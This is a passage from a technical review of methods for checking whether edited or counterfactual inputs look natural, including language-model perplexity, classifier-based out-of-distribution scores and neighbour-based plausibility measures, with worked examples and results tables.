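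However, the ratios below 1 mean that MiCE made the reviews more predictable. In a larger test on IMDb, the standard version changed 17.3% of the words, with a ratio of 0.981. A weaker version, which chose the masked words at random while training the editor, changed 30.2%, with a ratio of 0.952. The editor was trained from T5, which was also the scoring model, so the editor's replacements would probably receive a low loss. A score from an unrelated language model would be better evidence.

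An average over tokens can also miss an unlikely edit. One MiCE edit changed the rating at the end of a glowing review from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's answer switched to negative. This edit is useful because it suggests that the classifier relies heavily on numerical ratings. But few reviewers praise a film throughout and then give it 4/10, and the edit can hardly change the average because it affects only a token or two.

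Other researchers, including Madaan and colleagues, have used GPT-2 perplexity instead. GPT-2 predicts each token only from the preceding text, so its perplexities are not comparable with MiCE's ratios.

### A direct test on edited datasets

In 2021, Arora, Huang and He tested whether perplexity can identify edited text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They first divided a text's features into semantic features, which help determine the label, and background features, which are independent of it. In a review, the word "beautifully" is a semantic feature, while the choice between "movie" and "book" is a background feature. A background shift changes mainly the background features, such as a move from film reviews to book reviews. A semantic shift changes mainly the semantic features, such as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

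This distinction predicts which detector should work. If the two kinds of feature are independent, a perfect classifier's probability for label y is:

p(y | x) ∝ p(semantic features | y) × p(y)

A background shift cannot change the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its predicted label, because background features are equally probable under every label. Likelihood depends on both background and semantic features, but the many background features can obscure a change in a few semantic ones. Simulations with known probability distributions were consistent with this reasoning.

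For real text, Arora and colleagues took perplexity from their fine-tuned GPT-2 and confidence from the similarly sized RoBERTa classifier. As a third detector, they used the word-based classifier mentioned earlier, trained on labelled examples from each set, and called it an oracle. It shows how much of the difference between the sets was visible in word choice. Confidence scored higher than the oracle on one pair of news datasets (0.789 against 0.720), so the oracle isn't a true upper limit.

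On unedited datasets, the results largely followed the prediction. Confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity on 11 of the 12 background shifts. But a high AUROC did not always coincide with a drop in the classifier's accuracy. Perplexity separated SST-2 film comments from Yelp business reviews with an AUROC of 0.987, yet a classifier trained on the film comments was slightly more accurate on Yelp (94.4%) than on SST-2 (93.8%). Perplexity separated two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI, almost as well (0.967), and there the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9%.

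They then examined eight sets that researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The first contains the film reviews that crowd workers had edited to reverse the sentiment, with ordinary IMDb reviews as the reference data. The other seven contain sentence pairs, and their reference data come from MNLI, where the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. The table gives the AUROCs.

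| Set | How the inputs differ | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IMDb | Small human edits reverse the sentiment | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.775 |
| HANS | Templates produce pairs that share most words, but the second sentence does not follow | Background | 0.983 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| Negation | Second sentence ends "and false is not true" | Background | 0.445 | 0.605 | 0.999 |
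| Word Overlap | Second sentence ends "and true is true" | Background | 0.424 | 0.617 | 0.998 |
| Length Mismatch | First sentence ends with "and true is true" five times | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| Spelling Error | One word in the first sentence is misspelt | Background | 0.439 | 0.577 | 0.984 |
| Antonym | Second sentence repeats the first with an antonym | Semantic | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |
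| Numerical Reasoning | Pairs that test reasoning about quantities | Semantic | 0.275 | 0.758 | 0.997 |

Perplexity gave an AUROC below 0.5 on six of the eight sets. The oracle's AUROC was at least 0.973 on all the sentence-pair sets, so simple word counts contained enough information to recognise the inputs. The oracle's AUROC was lowest on the human edits to film reviews, which is weak evidence that those edits are natural.

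Arora and colleagues describe three causes of failure. The first affects confidence. Many of these sets target a shortcut that worked in training, such as treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The shortcut still appears in the new inputs, so the classifier answers confidently even when it is wrong.

The second is that some shifts are small. A short added phrase leaves most of the text unchanged, and the averages for edited and real text overlap. This explains AUROCs near 0.5, but not why those for Negation, Word Overlap and Spelling Error are below 0.5. One would expect a misspelling to raise perplexity. Perhaps the sentences used to make the edited sets were more predictable before editing. Comparing each edited sentence with its own original would show whether they were, but AUROC compares whole groups.

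The third cause is repetition, which lowers perplexity. If a model gives each word of "The room was hot in summer" a probability of 0.05, the sentence has a perplexity of 20. If the next sentence is "The room was cold in summer", the model can copy from the first, so it might give the five repeated words a probability of 0.8 each and "cold" a probability of 0.05. The perplexity of the pair is then only 6.3. HANS pairs also share most of their words, but perplexity still detects them, apparently because their template sentences differ enough from MNLI.

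### Low perplexity in unnatural text

The GPT-2 in those experiments had 117 million parameters, which is tiny by later standards. But repetition still produces low perplexity in a model over a hundred times larger. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, studied ways of making language models write about a chosen concept, such as carrots. They computed the perplexity of the resulting texts with OLMo2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. These are four of their examples:

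| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated with small variations | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A literary sentence about a young rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The least fluent text has the lowest perplexity, and a grammatical question has the highest. The question is short, so the model has little context for predicting each word, and the combination of "sound" and "carrot" is unexpected.

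Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and fluency across 48 combinations of language model and method. A language model rated the fluency, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with the researchers' (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

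That figure reflects the kind of damage in this experiment, since some methods made models repeat the concept over and over. The type-token ratio would also detect the Length Mismatch edits. Adding "and true is true" five times to a sentence of 15 different words brings it to 35 words, of which at most 18 are different, so the ratio falls from 1 to about 0.5. But a single ungrammatical word in a long review would barely change the ratio, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it will be sensitive enough for methods that do subtler damage.

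SLOR does not correct for repetition and can make the problem worse. Suppose a text repeats "Zimbabwe" until the model gives the next repetition a probability of 0.9. With the word's frequency of 0.000001 from the earlier example, each further repetition adds log(0.9 / 0.000001) = 13.7 to the sum, compared with an average of 3.22 per word for the fluent sentence.

A theoretical result also gives reason to doubt that better models will remove the problem entirely. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study Transformers that predict text one token at a time. They prove that, under a technical condition called compactness, if such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts incorrectly. The theorem does not show that such sequences are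 common among edited texts.

Editing tools can lower perplexity without obvious repetition. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) encoded short biographies from the internet as embeddings, altered the part of each embedding associated with gender, and used another model to turn the result back into text. They also reconstructed biographies from unaltered embeddings, which separates the effect of encoding and decoding from that of the gender edit. In the table below, LEACE is meant to erase gender from the embedding, while MiMiC and MiMiC+ move the embedding towards the other gender.

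| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | Mistral-7B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 104.67 | 22.62 |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 52.58 | 18.17 |
| LEACE | 53.42 | 18.82 |
| MiMiC | 51.55 | 18.29 |
| MiMiC+ | 48.84 | 19.14 |

Reconstructing the biographies without editing them halved their GPT-2 perplexity, and the gender edits then changed it by less than 4 points. A tester who compared the edited biographies only with the originals would have attributed a large gain in fluency to the edits. Avitan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction simplifies the text.

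In most comparisons, human readers showed no significant preference between the original and the edited biography, but they clearly preferred the original when MiMiC or MiMiC+ changed a woman's biography into a man's. The ranking of the three edits also depended on the scoring model. MiMiC+ had the lowest perplexity under GPT-2 and the highest under Mistral-7B.

Rewriting by a language model can have an even stronger effect. In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, Paneru (2026) trained three models to rewrite AI-generated passages in the style of the human originals. Under GPT-2, the human passages had a perplexity of 23.69, while rewrites by a fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 9.03. The Mistral rewrites were also longer, averaging 78 words compared with 51 for the human passages, and more repetitive, with 51% distinct words compared with 78%. Longer passages repeat more words, so length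 explains part of the difference in repetition.

Paneru concluded that text far more predictable than human writing is too smooth, but did not ask readers to judge it. A perplexity near that of human writing doesn't prove quality either. Of the other two models, BART-base, at 26.69, came slightly closer to the human passages than BART-large, at 27.15, even though Paneru had trained BART-base for only ten steps to check that the software worked.

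### Agreement with human ratings

Perplexity can still agree well with human judgement when the texts differ greatly in quality. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) collected sentences that eight programs had rewritten from informal to formal English or the reverse. Two people rated each of the 640 outputs from 0 to 100 on whether a native speaker could have written it in the intended style. Lai and colleagues computed the outputs' perplexity with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on text in that style.

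When the programs made informal text formal, their average perplexities had an absolute correlation of 0.96 with their average fluency ratings. When they made formal text informal, the correlation was 0.65. Agreement was weaker on individual outputs. Perplexity ordered pairs of outputs as the raters did 76% of the time for informal to formal and about 68% of the time for formal to informal, which correspond to 0.52 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

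Lai and colleagues suggest that informal writing is harder to judge because it need not be fluent in the usual sense, and the human raters also agreed less about it. Informal sentences written by people had a perplexity of 115, while one program's output had a perplexity of 24. Choosing the version with the lower perplexity would therefore favour the program's output over real informal English.

Much of the overall agreement came from differences between good and bad programs. For changes from formal to informal, the correlation within a single program's outputs was 0.03 or less for four of the eight programs. Testers often face the harder task of ranking one program's outputs, because they use one editing tool and want to know which of its outputs to discard.

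### Using perplexity on a test set

These results support checking whether perplexity falls within a range, instead of only checking it against an upper limit. This is the typicality test for single inputs, applied to the average log-probability per token. Suppose the middle 95% of real reviews have perplexities between 15 and 60. The table shows three edited reviews. The last column is the paired difference in log-perplexity, log PPL(edited) − log PPL(original), which is negative when the edit made the review more predictable.

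| Original perplexity | Edited perplexity | Within the range? | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | No, too low | −0.92 |
| 55 | 18 | Yes | −1.12 |
| 30 | 31 | Yes | +0.03 |

The first edit's perplexity falls below the range, so an upper limit alone would have accepted it. The second edit falls within the range because its perplexity is typical of a review, but the paired difference shows that the tool changed the style a great deal. That style change, as well as the change to the cue, could affect the classifier's answer. The third edit passes both checks, though its text could still be incoherent.

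A paired difference is easier to interpret alongside neutral rewrites by the same tool, such as the unedited reconstructions of Avitan and colleagues. If the neutral rewrites also have a paired difference of about −1.1, the second edit's large shift comes from the tool's style, not the new cue. Comparing the classifier's answers on the neutral and edited rewrites is then the fairer test, since both have that style.

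The scoring model should also match the kind of text being tested. Lai and colleagues scored the same human-written informal sentences with two versions of GPT-2. Perplexity was 115 under the version fine-tuned on informal text and 270 under the one fine-tuned on formal text. With the formal-text version, ordinary informal writing could look like a bad edit. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their scoring model on two million Yelp reviews for a similar reason.

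For small edits to long texts, the log-probabilities of individual tokens are more informative than either check. Suppose the scoring model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the original rating of 7 and 0.003 to the edited rating of 4 after a glowing review. The log-probability of that token falls by 4.6 nats, which is easy to detect, but the perplexity of a 230-token review rises by only 2%.

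## Feature distance and confidence scores from a trained classifier

Perplexity comes from a language model, which is usually separate from the classifier under test. A tester can instead take a naturalness score from the classifier itself. The classifier's last hidden layer produces an embedding of the input, and a final linear layer converts it into one number per class, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Feature scores measure how far the embedding is from the training inputs' embeddings, while confidence scores measure how strongly the logits favour a class.

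These scores take little extra computation, because the tester has to run the classifier on each edited input anyway and neither family requires a generative model. They may also identify inputs that are unusual for the tested model. A language model might give a low probability to film slang that appeared in thousands of the classifier's training reviews, but the classifier's embedding would probably place it among familiar examples.

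### Distances between embeddings

To compute the Mahalanobis distance, a tester finds the mean embedding μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings spread around their class means. If e(x) is the embedding of x, the score is:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The quantity after "min" is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean. If the dimensions vary independently, it is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance in that dimension.

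Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and there are two equally common classes, with means at (0, 0) and (0, 6). Within each class, the standard deviation is 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The table gives distances to the nearest class mean, so higher values indicate more unusual inputs.

| Embedding | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 1.78 | −0.97 |
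| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 15.89 |
| (12, 0) | 12 | 16 | −0.97 |

Euclidean distance ranks (4, 0) as more unusual than (0, 2). Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because embeddings in this class vary widely horizontally but hardly at all vertically.

The last column adds a background model. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) describes this model as a single Gaussian fitted to the training data regardless of class. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the squared distance under this Gaussian. In the example, the Gaussian has mean (0, 3) and variances 9 and 9.25, so the horizontal terms cancel. The embedding (12, 0) is four standard deviations from its class mean but gets the same relative distance as (4, 0). The relative distance would therefore not detect an editing tool that shifted every embedding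 horizontally.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines nearest-neighbour distance as the cosine distance from the test embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. This measure doesn't assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. For example, if the three nearest training embeddings have cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88 to the test embedding, the distance for k = 3 is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. A large distance suggests that training data are sparse around the input. The ImageNet experiments in *MahaVar* (2026) used k = 3 and a random 1% of the training set as reference data. The researchers chose k by comparing AUROCs on validation data, which requires examples of outliers.

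### Confidence from the logits

The three common confidence scores for logits z₁, …, z_K are:

- maximum softmax probability: max exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)
- maximum logit: max z_k
- energy: log Σ exp(z_j)

Higher values are meant to indicate more natural inputs, though some researchers reverse the sign of the energy. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 6 for cat, 2 for elephant and 1 for car. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5. The maximum softmax probability is 403.4 / 413.5 = 0.976, the maximum logit is 6, and the energy is log 413.5 = 6.02. The table compares this photograph with two others.

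| Logits (cat, elephant, car) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1) | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 |
| (3, −1, −2) | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 |
| (6, 5.5, 1) | 0.620 | 6 | 6.48 |

Softmax gives the same output for the first two rows because it depends only on the differences between logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a loss of information and proposes using the average gap between the highest logit and the others. This gap avoids softmax's compression of large differences, but it is also the same for the first two rows (4.5).

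The third row could be an image with both cat and elephant cues. Its maximum softmax probability is much lower than the first photograph's, but its energy is higher, since energy increases with every logit. An edit can therefore make an image less natural by one confidence score and more natural by another.

### The case that both families answer the wrong question

According to Li and colleagues, feature scores measure whether an input's embedding is far from the training embeddings, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. They argue that neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

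In their first experiment, Li and colleagues estimate how much information the embeddings contain for telling ordinary images from unfamiliar ones. For four ImageNet classifiers, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled embeddings of both kinds of image, and tested it on new embeddings. Ordinary detectors never see labelled outliers, so they use the oracle's AUROC as an upper limit for any feature score and treat the shortfall from 1 as irreducible error. The limit is approximate, because a score with a curved boundary could in principle beat a linear classifier. Even for the largest model they tested, a DINOv2 network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the shortfall was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the standard ImageNet set.

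The embeddings often contained useful information that Mahalanobis distance did not use. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the embeddings of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC for each set of outliers. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the choice did not transfer to other kinds of outliers. For one vision transformer, 32 directions chosen on ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those photographs but worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. Tuning a feature score on blurred images could likewise make it worse at detecting cut-and-paste edits.

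Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance of ImageNet embeddings with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. As they did so, the model fitted the training embeddings less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. High-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance gives little weight, were evidently useful for finding these outliers.

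In a simpler case, they trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on its three classes, but its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes the two. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

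This is a clear failure if the aim is to detect dogs, but it matters less if the aim is to find out which features the classifier uses. If an edit turned a cat into a dog and the embedding barely changed, the tester would learn that the classifier ignores the difference, but not whether the edited image was natural. The overlap may also depend on randomness in training, and a second classifier with different starting weights might separate the two animals.

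A low confidence score may reflect uncertainty about the label rather than an input from outside the training distribution. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. These photographs are in-distribution, but confidence scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, although ImageNet has no class for striped textures. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, maximum softmax probability also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images across 14 models and three image collections.

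Confidence scores from language classifiers can do even worse. Li and colleagues tested a BART model trained on the sentence pairs in MNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs, every confidence score also accepted at least 95% of SNLI pairs, so none was better than guessing. Perplexity, by contrast, separated the two datasets well in the experiments described earlier.

They also tested several remedies:

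- **Combining scores.** Adding standardised Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some models detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or wildlife photographs.
- **Outlier exposure.** This trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of known outliers. It improved the detection of most unseen classes but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by over 10%. It also changes the model that the tester wanted to study.
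- **An extra class for outliers.** A classifier for keyboards and porcupines learnt a third class from pictures of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters or mice.
- **Uncertainty about the model's weights.** Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much plausible versions of a classifier disagree. In a Bayesian experiment, this disagreement shrank as the training data grew, which made outliers harder to detect.
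- **Larger models.** These did better, but their improvement on ImageNet-OOD was slow.

### Later methods, hubs and residuals

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to this critique and largely supports it. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels did as well. These experiments used a classifier's responses to having parts of its network switched off, so the difference in performance is not limited to ordinary embeddings.

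Balachandran also shows that a mistake in the reference data can make a detector look much worse than it is. On a document dataset, memos were supposed to be the outliers, but both the classifier's training data and the reference data included them. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos from both datasets and retrained the classifier.

Anyone scoring edited photographs should check whether the reference data include the originals. If they do, an edit's nearest neighbour may be its own original, which would make the edit seem familiar. Removing the originals from the reference data prevents this, although the classifier may still have been trained on them.

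In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) try to improve the scores by examining the part of the embedding that does not affect the logit for the predicted class. If w is the weight vector for that class and z is the embedding, the part of z that points along w determines the logit, and the rest is called the residual.

For example, suppose w = (1, 0, 0) and two inputs have embeddings (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). Both get a logit of 3 for the predicted class, but their residuals are (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). If residuals in this class usually point along (0, 1, 0), the cosine similarity to that direction is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, so the second looks less like a member of the class. CORE standardises this similarity and the energy, then adds them.

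Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 existing scores. For each classifier, the table gives average AUROCs over eight collections of unfamiliar images. The last column also includes a fifth classifier, trained on CIFAR-100.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
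| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.810 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings scaled to equal length | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

CORE had the highest average, but Mahalanobis distance computed on scaled embeddings came within 0.013 of it. The residual may also detect differences that have little effect on the classifier's answer, since the logit for the predicted class does not depend on it.

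Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than guessing on the vision transformer (ViT). Yang and colleagues attribute this to hubness, a property of high-dimensional data in which a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. An unusual input can then seem familiar because it is near a hub. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubness in several common embeddings. In the least affected case, DINOv2 embeddings of ImageNet, the top 1% of points appeared in other points' lists of five nearest neighbours over four times as often as average, while 10% of points appeared in no list.

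The amount of reference data also matters. The ImageNet figures in the table come from about 1% of the training set. For nearest-neighbour distance on the ViT, the figure was 0.448 with that sample, 0.370 with 10% of the training set and 0.778 with all of it. Because more data did not always raise the figure, a tester with a small reference sample should check the score on known cases before relying on it.

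No distance measure will help if the embedding has lost the relevant information. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a version of this for classifiers whose embeddings vary almost entirely along the directions that separate the training classes. If unfamiliar inputs resemble ordinary ones along those directions and vary little along the others, nearest-neighbour distances for the two groups must have nearly the same distribution. The dogs that overlapped with cats are a similar case.

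Small editing artefacts may be hard to detect for a similar reason. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that nearest-neighbour distance misses subtle structural anomalies because variation along the main directions is so much larger. It reports that traditional methods also did badly on high-frequency noise, the kind of trace an image editor might leave.

### How close the benchmarks come to a minimal edit

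The benchmarks behind these figures mostly contain whole images of subjects outside the classifier's training classes. For ImageNet classifiers, Yang and colleagues used photographs of unseen objects, scenes, wildlife and textures. For CIFAR-100, they included house numbers and handwritten digits. None of these collections contains real photographs with only one feature changed.

Outliers tend to be easier to detect when their content differs more from the training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.795 for maximum softmax probability on images far in meaning from the training classes, and 0.680 on the full ImageNet-21K collection. Part of the gap arises because some images treated as outliers in the full collection contain objects from the training classes. Still, the higher figure is a poor guide to performance on small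 edits.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) included two simple alterations of CIFAR-10 images: flipping them and adding small adversarial changes to their pixels. Mahalanobis distance, energy and a third score all placed these images closer to ordinary photographs than they placed butterflies or handwritten digits. This may be correct for flipped photographs, which are often natural, but it is more worrying for adversarial images, because their changes are designed to mislead the classifier.

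Jaziri and colleagues also extend the proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that no score can detect every kind of outlier. They show that, under broad conditions, two different kinds of outlier can produce exactly the same distribution of scores as ordinary data.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method closer to ordinary editing. It uses a diffusion model, guided by an energy score, to repaint real images until they lie near the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. But it uses these images to train a detector. They would not be a fair test of the energy score, because that score helped create them.

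In text, the human-edited film reviews described earlier are a direct example of small edits, and a classifier's confidence detected them poorly.

Some image benchmarks resemble the result of deleting an object. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers on versions of it, then showed them landscapes with no bird. On average, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

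Ming and colleagues also varied how often the background matched the bird in training. An energy threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 59.9% of the empty landscapes when the background matched half the time, and so was no help in identifying the bird, and 74.4% when it matched 90% of the time. The results varied by about 12 points between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the same trend appeared on other datasets.

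Zohrabi and colleagues later compared more scores on images that contain a misleading cue without the object it usually accompanies. For Waterbirds, these were again empty landscapes. For UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, they were backgrounds without a car, some with another object that usually appears beside one. For CelebA, where the classifier recognises hair colour, they were bald men. Spurious ImageNet contains photographs of things such as bird feeders without the birds that usually visit them. The table gives AUROCs.

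| Score | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.831 |
| Energy | 0.620 | 0.384 | 0.454 | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.578 | 0.584 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.594 | 0.474 | 0.336 | 0.688 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.986 | 0.911 | 0.545 | 0.774 |

On UrbanCars, the classifier tended to be more confident about scenes without a car than about ordinary test images. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances were far better at telling the two apart, but on Spurious ImageNet both did worse than softmax confidence. On Waterbirds, cut-and-paste traces may also have helped the distances, because the ordinary images had them and the empty landscapes didn't.

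### Circularity when an edit changes a cue

A tester uses an edited input to find out which cues the classifier relies on, but the classifier's confidence also depends on those cues. Confidence therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the input was natural, even with a better benchmark.

Let b be 1 for a picture of a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Let d be the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, so that the probability of "waterbird" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). The table shows three classifiers that give the same output for a waterbird on water.

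| Classifier | Waterbird on water | Same waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background: d = 4g | 98% waterbird | 98% landbird |
| Uses only the bird: d = 4b | 98% waterbird | 98% waterbird |
| Uses both: d = 2b + 2g | 98% waterbird | 50% each |

Every row uses the same edited picture, so its naturalness does not vary. Confidence falls only for the classifier that uses both cues, and it would fall just as far for a real photograph of a waterbird on land. Confidence stays high for the classifier that relies entirely on the background, even though the edited background no longer matches the bird. It would be just as high if the bird had a crude white outline, as long as the outline affected neither cue.

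Discarding low-confidence edits can bias the test. Suppose a tester edits 100 pictures of waterbirds to show them on land. The classifier confidently follows the background in 60 pictures and the bird in 10. In the other 30, its confidence is near 50% and its answers split evenly. Overall, it follows the background 75% of the time. If the tester discards the 30 uncertain cases as unnatural, the figure rises to 86%, which makes the classifier seem more dependent on the background than it is.

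Real training images with conflicting cues can look suspicious too. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) scored the Waterbirds training images by sensitivity to perturbations rather than by confidence. It flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The conflicting combinations were rare, but all of these images were part of the data that defined the training distribution. Zohrabi and colleagues use an artificial dataset to illustrate the same problem with low confidence.

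Feature distances are less directly tied to the answer but share some of this circularity. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an edit that moved an embedding from one class mean to the other would leave it with a distance of zero. If the classifier responded only partly and the embedding stopped halfway, at (0, 3), its squared Mahalanobis distance would be 36. Whether the edit looked natural would therefore depend on how strongly the classifier responded to it.

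A partial remedy is to check whether the edited images of waterbirds on land score similarly to real photographs of waterbirds on land, if these are available. A lower score for the edited images would suggest a problem other than the conflict between cues, such as a visible seam. Zohrabi and colleagues use a related idea in their own score. They divide each class into groups using the mistakes of a simple classifier, then measure the distance to the nearest group mean, so waterbirds on land can have their own group mean. This score averaged an AUROC of 0.850 over five datasets, compared with 0.803 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.619 for maximum softmax probability.

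Embeddings can also come from a network that has not learnt the tested classifier's shortcuts. On Waterbirds, Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on the dataset generally made detection worse, especially for feature scores. Embeddings from a network without that training may therefore work better for checking whether an edited picture is natural, but they can't show which pictures are unusual for the tested classifier.

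## Neighbour distances, reconstruction error and image-set distances for counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual explanation is an edited input that changes a model's decision while staying close to the original. If a bank's model rejects an application for a loan of €20,000, the explanation might be an otherwise identical application for €17,000 that the model accepts. Most programs that generate such inputs look for the x′ that minimises a sum of two terms:

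loss(f(x′), y′) + C × d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model f outputs the desired y′. The second penalises distance from the original x, and C sets the balance between them. Neither term requires x′ to resemble real data, so the search can produce a nonsensical x′, such as one with a negative income. Researchers therefore check whether x′ resembles real data, which they call plausibility, using scores from outlier detection and scores of their own.

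### Distance to real examples of the new class

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, compare two distances. Let a be the training example nearest to x′ among those that the model correctly assigns to the new class, and let b be the nearest such example to a. The score is:

P(x′) = d(x′, a) / d(a, b)

A value near 1 means x′ is about as far from a as a is from other real data, and a high value means x′ is isolated. On a dataset of flower measurements, one search method's edit of a flower scored 0.82, and another method's edit of the same flower scored 12.98. The second method looks for the input with the highest probability of the new class within a set distance, so its edits can be far from the data. Most of its edits (86.7%) scored between 0 and 3, but some scored about 14.

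This ratio is the one-neighbour version of the local outlier factor (LOF). The general version uses k neighbours:

1. For each of the k real examples nearest to x′, take its distance from x′ or its distance from its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger.
2. Average these k values to get R(x′), the typical spacing around x′.
3. Compute R for each of the k neighbours in the same way.
4. Divide R(x′) by each neighbour's R, and average the k ratios.

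With k = 1, this gives P(x′), except that values below 1 become 1.

Suppose the real examples of the new class lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20. The table lists scores for three edited inputs, where a higher score means a more unusual input.

| Edited input | Nearest real example | One-neighbour ratio | LOF with two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 / 1 = 2.00 | 1.67 |
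| 30 | 20 | 10 / 17 = 0.59 | 8.14 |

The one-neighbour ratio ranks 30 as more natural than 5, although 5 is five times closer to real data. The example at 20 is itself an outlier, 17 units from its nearest neighbour, so 30's distance of 10 from it is small by comparison. Laugel and colleagues use one neighbour because they think a single real example nearby is enough to make an edit plausible. But that example could be a data-entry error, and the more isolated it is, the farther an edit can be from it and still pass. Using a second neighbour solves the problem here, though several scattered outliers could cause it again.

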